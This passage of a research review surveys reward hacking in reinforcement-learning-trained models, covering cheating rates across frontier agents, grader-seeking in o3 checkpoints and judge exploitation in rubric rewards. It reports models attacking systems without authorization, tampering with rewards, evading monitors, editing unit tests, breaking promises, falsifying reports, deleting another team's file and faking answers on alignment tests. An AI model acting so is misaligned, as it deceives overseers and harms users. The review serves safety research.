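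In August 2026 Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that in simulated tests this model launched unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but behaved well in tests without a clear grader. This failure is narrower than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues found, because the model misbehaved where there was a reward to pursue. Because the environments were chosen for their weaknesses, the result shows how bad the effect can get, but not how much of it occurs in ordinary training, where most environments may be sound.

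### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the broadest comparison of current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one, working as an agent (a model that acts through tools), cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) took from the same test.

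| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and three Google DeepMind models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All the large developers now rely on reinforcement learning, so it does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

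We can't tell from the spread why the models differ. They vary in size, data, safety training and the quality of their training environments, and Gray Swan did not compare versions of one model that differ only in the training reward. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a verifier. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Carelessness could explain that as easily as training on an exploitable test suite.

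Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity problems under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary prompt, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 37.1% of the attempts that passed did so by cheating. On average, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the problem honestly only 26.1% of the time. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, but four models cheated more when told not to. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating, including one by a US government agency that found it in 0.3% of logs.

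The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found cheating to be just as widespread in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that some models recognized that an action was against the rules and took it anyway. UK AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

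Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94% of teammates cheated too, even though such agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On new problems with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. Gray Swan's figures therefore may not predict how the same models behave in teams.

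### Does more training make a model side with its grader?

Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four checkpoints of one model. These were copies saved at different stages of an o3 training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is difficult because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.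 They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If $R$ is the rate of some behaviour, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader for}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader against}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

The first rate comes from the copy that believes the grader favours the behaviour, and the second from the copy that believes the grader opposes it. A positive $\Delta$ means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other authority's. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

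The team first tested matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anything they read.

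Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both rows, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. A second task, in which the model could get ahead only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. Before any fine-tuning on documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Learning that the grader rewards honesty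 changed its behaviour, so the late checkpoint could act honestly but did so mainly when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

The method also detected models that had learned to hack tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used RLVR to train two open models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the unit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit test files.

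This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning itself strengthens the tendency, but it comes from a single run. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing documents, although the team checked this and several other explanations and judged none of them sufficient to explain the increase. These checkpoints also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models.

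### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A policy can earn reward with a different trick in each environment or with one strategy that works in all of them, such as working out what the grader checks and then satisfying it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

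An invented example shows why. Suppose training lasts 2,000 steps, split evenly among the environments, and each step multiplies the odds of any strategy that earns reward in that step's environment by 1.01. Each environment has its own trick, which starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. Reasoning about the grader earns reward in every environment but starts at odds of 1 to 1 billion. With two environments, each trick is rewarded for 1,000 steps and reaches odds of about 21 to 1, while reasoning about the grader reaches 0.44 to 1. With 100 environments, each trick is rewarded for only 20 steps and reaches about 1 to 820. Reasoning about the grader is still rewarded for all 2,000 steps and reaches 0.44 to 1, about 360 times the odds of any one trick.

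*Physics of RL*, the earlier toy model, finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, the most important assumption is that learning in one environment carries over to the others. The comment adds that explicit reasoning about reward might also improve faster with practice than other strategies, and so win even if it starts out ineffective.

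Variety favors honest general skills in the same way, and if the verifiers are accurate, these skills receive at least as much reward as gaming the grader. Variety alone therefore does not determine which of the two spreads. But developers want varied environments because variety makes RLVR produce broadly capable models. The theory implies that narrowing the training to avoid reward-seeking would sacrifice some of that benefit.

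### When the fault is no longer in one verifier

If a policy has learned one trick for one test suite, a developer can stop it by repairing the test suite. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, for example, a better check removed the shortcut entirely. A general disposition to look for exploits would remain after such a repair. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after the developers of the Qwen models blocked the ones the agents had been using to cheat.

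It would also undermine the reassuring result that pass/fail training raises false positives only in proportion to correct answers, because a policy that successfully exploited one verifier would then search for flaws in all of them.

Even a perfect verifier would not remove a policy's disposition to seek reward once the policy had it. When only correct programs pass, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developer's intentions both write correct programs and earn the full reward, so training favours neither. Accurate verifiers can keep a developer from reinforcing exploits in the first place, but the developer cannot use them to determine which kind of model it has trained.

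The difference would appear where checking is weaker. METR expects something similar to test hacking wherever training uses reinforcement learning, including on tasks that no program grades. On those tasks, a model could learn to convince a judge instead of doing what the user asked. Højmark and colleagues also warn that reward-seeking models may do well on alignment tests because those tests reward good behaviour. They reproduce transcripts, chosen for effect, in which models identified a test of reward-seeking and gave the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

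It is uncertain how far current models pursue high scores. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this pursuit in today's models as a form of misalignment that is still somewhat incoherent.

### How much developers have under control

The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table are evidence that developers can limit the problem, and OpenAI's models may have improved quickly. In June 2026 METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Five months later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The two tests differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. More capable models do not consistently cheat more. Rogero reviews several comparisons that reach opposite conclusions. In one, SpecBench, the more capable models cheated less.

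RLVR also produces real gains. METR checks its capability results for successful reward hacks and excludes those it finds. Lambert notes that by METR's measure, o3 could still work independently for longer than any earlier model. In Kouremetis's audit, removing every cheated pass lowered the average success rate by about 15 points, but most of it remained. Some models did much worse, with pass rates up to five times their honest success rates.

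The Decoder reports that UK AISI warns the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant, because stronger models could find cheats that are harder to detect and more harmful when they work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind these incidents had become less common in successive models, and tentatively credited better training environments. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. Anthropic has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

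## Are rubrics a better reward than a learned preference model?

When no program can check a response, the developer has to choose between a learned reward model and a rubric. A rubric resembles a verifier because it breaks quality into yes-or-no questions. But language models answer those questions and usually write them too.

### From criteria to a number

Physicians wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Having experts write criteria is too expensive for most training sets. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini a reference answer to each of about 40,000 medical and science questions and asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question. The models wrote 7.5 on average.

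One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting all of it quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. The table lists four of the seven criteria for this question, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues assign to each category. Suppose a response applies the formula and explains partial correction, but then advises 150 mEq "or up to the full 780 if needed".

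| Criterion | Weight | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Clearly recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Says what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Reward | | 2.7/3.0 = 0.90 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

The arithmetic in the last row is exact, but one model chose the criteria and their weights, and another judges whether an answer with two doses counts as a clear recommendation. Even the strict judge can deduct only a third of the total for the dose, although the dose is what could harm the patient. A judge that sees the whole list and gives one grade from 1 to 10 can let the dose outweigh everything else, but then nobody can trace the grade to a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle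 but easier to interpret.

Wording can also reverse what a criterion rewards. A pitfall should reward a response for avoiding a mistake, but the published rubric for the bicarbonate question has a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks", with a weight of −1. A response that leaves out the warning correctly loses a point under that weight, but a literal judge using the category weight of 0.9 would reward the omission. In one experiment, removing every pitfall left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models find it hard to anticipate the mistakes worth penalizing, and confusing wording might be another reason.

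On concrete criteria, judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and two human reviewers agreed on 89.6%. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found 89.3% agreement on 664 criteria, using responses from many points in a training run. The total score can still be wrong. If disagreements were independent, a judge with 89.3% agreement would match a person on every criterion of a seven-criterion rubric only about 45% of the time.

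LLM judges agree with people less on matters of opinion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on a checkable criterion, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective criteria. Clearer wording may not close the gap. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting rubrics for clarity made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

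### The case for rubrics

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Rubric System* that a learned reward model compresses many preferences into one opaque score. A developer who finds that the model favours padded answers has to collect new comparisons and retrain it, whereas a rubric can be read and edited directly.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had to make such an edit in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. In early experiments, their models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The team added the same requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. The response had to address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. They call this regularization, although it improves the reward rather than restraining the optimizer.

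Rubrics also need less data. A reward model can learn to score responses from stronger models if it sees enough of them, but *Chasing the Tail* notes that successful cases used up to 20 million samples. Specialized fields such as medicine rarely have that many. With rubrics, a model can compare just two responses and write a criterion that expresses a general principle.

Finally, a rubric directs the judge's attention to content. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, many because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Three learned reward models picked the better response between 47% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. Judges that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%. Because the pairs were chosen to mislead superficial judgement, the reward models' low scores are less informative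 than the comparison between rubrics. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with rubrics written by human experts than with those they wrote themselves. Their own rubrics covered explicit instructions well but tended to miss unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

### What the first studies compared

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a grade from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. It also scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. None of their baselines was a learned preference model.

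A smaller experiment, trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, helps to explain the gain.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

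A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and a rubric written from the reference answer adds 12. Much of the advantage over a plain grade could therefore come from information in the reference answer. HealthBench also favours this kind of training because it too scores responses with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini marked responses in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is more reliable evidence.

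Rubrics helped weak judges most, though not consistently. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, they raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score was 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without them.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared their method with learned reward models. To write checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations, they had four small models respond to each instruction and a 72-billion-parameter model list the ways a response could fail. The large model then scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 such scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, they included its result in the average.

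They used the weighted totals to choose the better of two responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of comparisons. They trained other copies on pairs ranked by two leading reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), or by the large model without a checklist. Higher scores are better in every column.

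| Source of the ranking | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Large model, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Large model with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved all five scores, and they clearly made the large model a better teacher. But the title is too strong, because Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Those two benchmarks measure which response a judge prefers overall, which is close to what a reward model estimates. The other three are closer to what a checklist measures, since they test whether a response satisfies particular instructions.

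The reward models also predicted human choices better than the checklists did on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On its safety questions, Skywork scored 93.0% and the checklists scored 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues note that accuracy on such tests poorly predicts how well a reward works in training.

This experiment is only a weak test of resistance to overoptimization. Both responses in each pair came from the starting model, and DPO does not use the reward to score new responses as the policy changes. Training therefore could not keep steering the policy toward new reward errors, as a long reinforcement learning run can.

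### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* asks which errors in a reward do the most damage. Rank everything the starting policy might write in response to a prompt by true quality, from 0 to 1, so that a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of the others. The proxy ranks the same responses but puts some in the wrong order. If a response has true rank $r^*$, let its proxy rank be $u = f(r^*)$. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective gives each response a weight of $e^{u/\beta}$, so the policy's win rate against the starting policy is

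$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true rank of the response the proxy ranks at $u$, and $w(u)$ is that response's weight, scaled so that the weights average 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the response at the top of the proxy's ranking gets about 150 times the weight of the middle one, so the win rate depends mostly on the true ranks of the responses the proxy ranks highest. Reordering the responses does not change how many receive each score, so the KL depends only on $\beta$. The theorem can therefore compare good and bad proxies at exactly the same KL.

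*Chasing the Tail* plots win rate against KL for several kinds of proxy error. In the "top c% wrong" curves, the proxy reverses the order of the best $c$% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. In the "worst c% wrong" curves, it reverses the order of only the worst $c$%. The table applies the formula with $c = 50$.

| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
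|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

At low KL, the errors make little difference. As KL grows, reversing the order of the worst half of responses stops mattering because the policy no longer writes them. Reversing the order of the best half causes overoptimization because the policy ends up writing the response the proxy ranks highest, which is actually average. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that a reward needs to rank only the best responses correctly. If the top 10% are in the right order, the win rate approaches the ideal curve at moderate KL, and if the top 40% are, it is nearly ideal at every KL.

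That conclusion is limited because these curves reverse responses only within their own region. If the proxy instead swaps the best tenth with the worst tenth, the formula gives a win rate of 33% at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 90% for a correct proxy. Misjudging bad responses is harmless only if none of them gets a top score, and reward hacking produces bad responses with top scores. So a rubric has to distinguish excellent responses from very good ones and also reject bad responses that look excellent.

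### Refining a rubric with pairs of excellent responses

Rubrics often fail to separate the best responses, because several meet every criterion and get the same score, which gives GRPO no signal for choosing between them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) finds that this gets worse during training, because a fixed rubric becomes less able to distinguish between the policy's responses as the policy improves.

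*Chasing the Tail* breaks the ties by refining the rubric in rounds. It starts with a pool of responses from strong models and a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. Each round scores the pool and gives the two top responses to GPT-4.1, which identifies what distinguishes them and adds, splits or rewrites criteria to capture the difference. The next round uses the new rubric.

One prompt describes a girl with pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also included a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response mentioned. That response scored 25 out of 27 under the refined rubric, and the other scored 22.

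The example also shows how much rubric scores still depend on the judge. The judge gave the winning response 3 points for connecting the eye pain to an infected sinus or tear duct and 1 point for naming other nerves at risk, but the response as printed in the paper's appendix does neither. The appendix may have shortened the responses. If it did not, the winner should have lost 21 to 22.

To test the method, *Chasing the Tail* trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to score responses against the rubrics. The larger GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. On general prompts, the policy trained on the initial rubrics won 31.3% of comparisons. Refining the rubrics with one pair of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised this to 33.5%, and using one pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro instead raised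 it to 36.8%. With four pairs drawn from the responses of 16 leading models, the policy won 39.7%. The initial rubrics were already a large improvement on the starting model, which won 5.2%, but training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses worked better than the initial rubrics, winning 35.9%.

In direct measurements, pairs from the stronger model improved the rubrics' accuracy most among high-scoring responses, while pairs from the weaker model helped more among low-scoring ones. The rubrics that were more accurate on high-scoring responses also trained better policies, which fits the theorem.

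*Chasing the Tail* reports that, in longer runs on health and finance prompts, rubrics refined with better and more varied responses led to less overoptimization than the initial rubrics or those refined on a single pair. The theorem gives a reason to expect that the win rate will still decline, but later and by less. If the proxy reverses the order of the best half of responses, the win rate peaks at a KL of about 0.6 and eventually falls to 50%. If it reverses only the best tenth, the win rate peaks at a KL of about 2.3 and falls no lower than 90%.

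### Against a learned reward model

Those results compare rubrics with other rubrics. In an appendix, *Chasing the Tail* also trains reward models on the health prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and preferences from GPT-4.1. Scores in the HealthBench column are out of 1.

| Reward in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the starting policy's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
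| Reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with one Gemini 2.5 Pro pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined with four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubrics refined with four pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The initial rubrics lost to the ordinary reward model by 5 points and matched it on HealthBench, so switching to a rubric did not help by itself. The advantage came from refinement, which also added information. The best rubrics used responses from 16 leading models, while the reward models were trained on pairs from at most two. The fairest comparison is between the reward model trained on both sources and the rubrics refined with four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs. Their win rates differ by less than a point, though the rubrics did better on HealthBench.

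The reward models also had 8 billion parameters and learned from only 5,000 comparisons, or 10,000 when the researchers combined both sources. The judge for the rubrics was GPT-4.1-mini, a general model with considerable medical knowledge. Refined rubrics are probably the better choice for a developer with few comparisons and access to such a judge, but a developer with millions of comparisons cannot conclude much from this experiment. The appendix gives one result for each reward model and no training curve, so it does not show which kind of reward would decline first under longer optimization.

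The win rate also doesn't test whether the rubrics capture what people want, because GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the reward models' training preferences and chose the winners. *Chasing the Tail* deliberately used one model for all three roles, following the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to measure overoptimization, to remove any disagreement between the rubric's author and the final judge. In ordinary use, that disagreement is one of the main sources of error. The win rates therefore measure how well a list of criteria can stand in for GPT-4.1's overall preference. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria, although a language model still does the grading. The score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which suggests that refinement improved more than agreement with GPT-4.1.

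Jia and colleagues offer further evidence that a judge with written criteria can replace a reward model. Their judge follows a fixed general guideline but writes new criteria for every pair of responses it compares. It scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, according to which response is better and by how much. This method gave stable gains over a learned reward model in their reinforcement learning experiments. They abandoned fixed rubrics with weighted sums because they think these distinguish too poorly between open-ended responses and can still be gamed. Their result therefore supports judging with explicit criteria more than the usual rubric reward.

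### Closer to a verifier or a reward model?

Whether rubrics are a better reward than a learned preference model depends on the criterion. "Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours" contains its own reference answer, so a judge marking it does nearly the same job as a model-based verifier. Judging "Has a logical flow of information", from one of Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, requires the kind of opinion that a preference model learns to predict. The agreement figures in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* also differ between these two kinds of criteria.

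As a whole, though, a rubric reward behaves more like a learned reward model under optimization. It has many levels, so it lacks the protection a pass/fail reward gets from treating all accepted responses alike. In the cavernous sinus example, wrongly crediting one criterion worth 2 of 27 points would raise a response's reward by 0.074. With the KL coefficient used in *Chasing the Tail*, $\beta = 0.01$, the exact solution would multiply that response's odds by about 1,600. *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that judges do make this error, sometimes crediting content that is entirely absent.

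A perfect judge would not remove the problem, because the rubrics are incomplete. In the rubric collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analysed, 90.2% of the weight is for including something and only 8.6% is for avoiding faults. A response could include everything on the rubric, add several false claims, and still receive most of the reward.

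## What happens when training against a rubric runs long?

Four studies from 2026 trained models against rubrics for hundreds of steps and graded the results with a stronger measure than the training judge. In most of their runs, the training reward kept rising after the stronger measure had stalled or begun to fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen with learned reward models. The studies disagree about how much of this to attribute to the judge, to what the rubric leaves out, and to adding up points.

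### Fooling the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. One judge supplied the reward. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses against the same criteria, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judging.

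The team did each training run twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong, more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

To measure how much of the policy's progress was real, they looked only at criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint and not at the one before:

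$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits a response about the swollen calf for urging prompt care (weight 1.0) and for asking about breathlessness (weight 0.7), but all three panel members find no question about breathlessness. The exploitation rate is then 0.7/1.7, or 41%. A credit counts as exploited only if all three panel members reject it, so the team treats its figures as lower bounds.

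| Judge in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the policy's latest apparent gains. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

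The rate can rise even if the judge gets no worse, because as real improvement runs out, errors make up a growing share of whatever the judge newly credits. The panel's own scores are easier to interpret. In the same medical run, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward climbed to the end. Scores on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as an outside check, followed a similar curve with the weak judge, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then falling to 0.277, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. These declines are overoptimization by the strict definition, though a mild case, since the policy finished well above where it began.

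GPT-5.4 then described why the judge had failed in each of 53,447 wrongly credited cases. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement. For example, if a criterion required the response to urge prompt care and give a possible clot as the reason, the judge might credit a response that only urged care. In 35%, it credited something the response had never stated, such as a possible clot when the response only listed clot symptoms. In the other 29%, it accepted something merely related, such as a remark about poor circulation. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

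So as training went on, the policy did more of what a lenient judge had always accepted, rather than inventing new tricks. All of these errors favour responses that touch on many topics briefly, and that habit earns reward on almost every prompt, much as listing trains by name did on every train puzzle.

### Which biases a policy finds first

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting biases of their own. They call their test environment CHERRL. One judge marks the response against the rubric in the usual way, and another looks for a single irrelevant feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

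$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The bonus rewarded one of four features: a set of favoured words, a fixed three-part layout, a warm closing phrase, or praise of the response itself. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks, health questions and instruction following. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the rewarded feature. The proxy reward then kept rising while the rubric score flattened or fell.

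The table lists those six runs by the step at which hacking began. Hacking counts as having begun once the bonus was visibly raising the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. The odds ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking.

| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins |
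|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

Features already common in good responses spread early, because training on the rubric was reinforcing them. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor responses and took several times as long to spread. The "conditional advantage" in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the same effect for faulty verifiers. However, six runs cannot separate this effect from that of rarity, and Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity is why hacking never appeared in the other two runs.

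Self-praise eventually did the most harm, but neither case of it would have shown up in a run of 300 steps. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without any planted bias scored 47.4, and the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. Shrinking the bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. For the favoured words on health questions, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3.

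Even a bias of 0.3 is large, since it gives a stock phrase as much reward as meeting nearly a third of the rubric. Few natural biases can be that large, so these runs probably hack sooner than ordinary ones would. They still show how hard hacking is to detect from outside. Some of the damage barely showed up in scores on the Arena-Hard benchmark. A monitor that read samples from single training steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when it could see the proxy score. An agent that compared early responses with late ones caught it in all six.

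### Satisfying the rubric and answering worse

With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three panel models to compare the trained medical policy with the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

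The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the policy had lost ground.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
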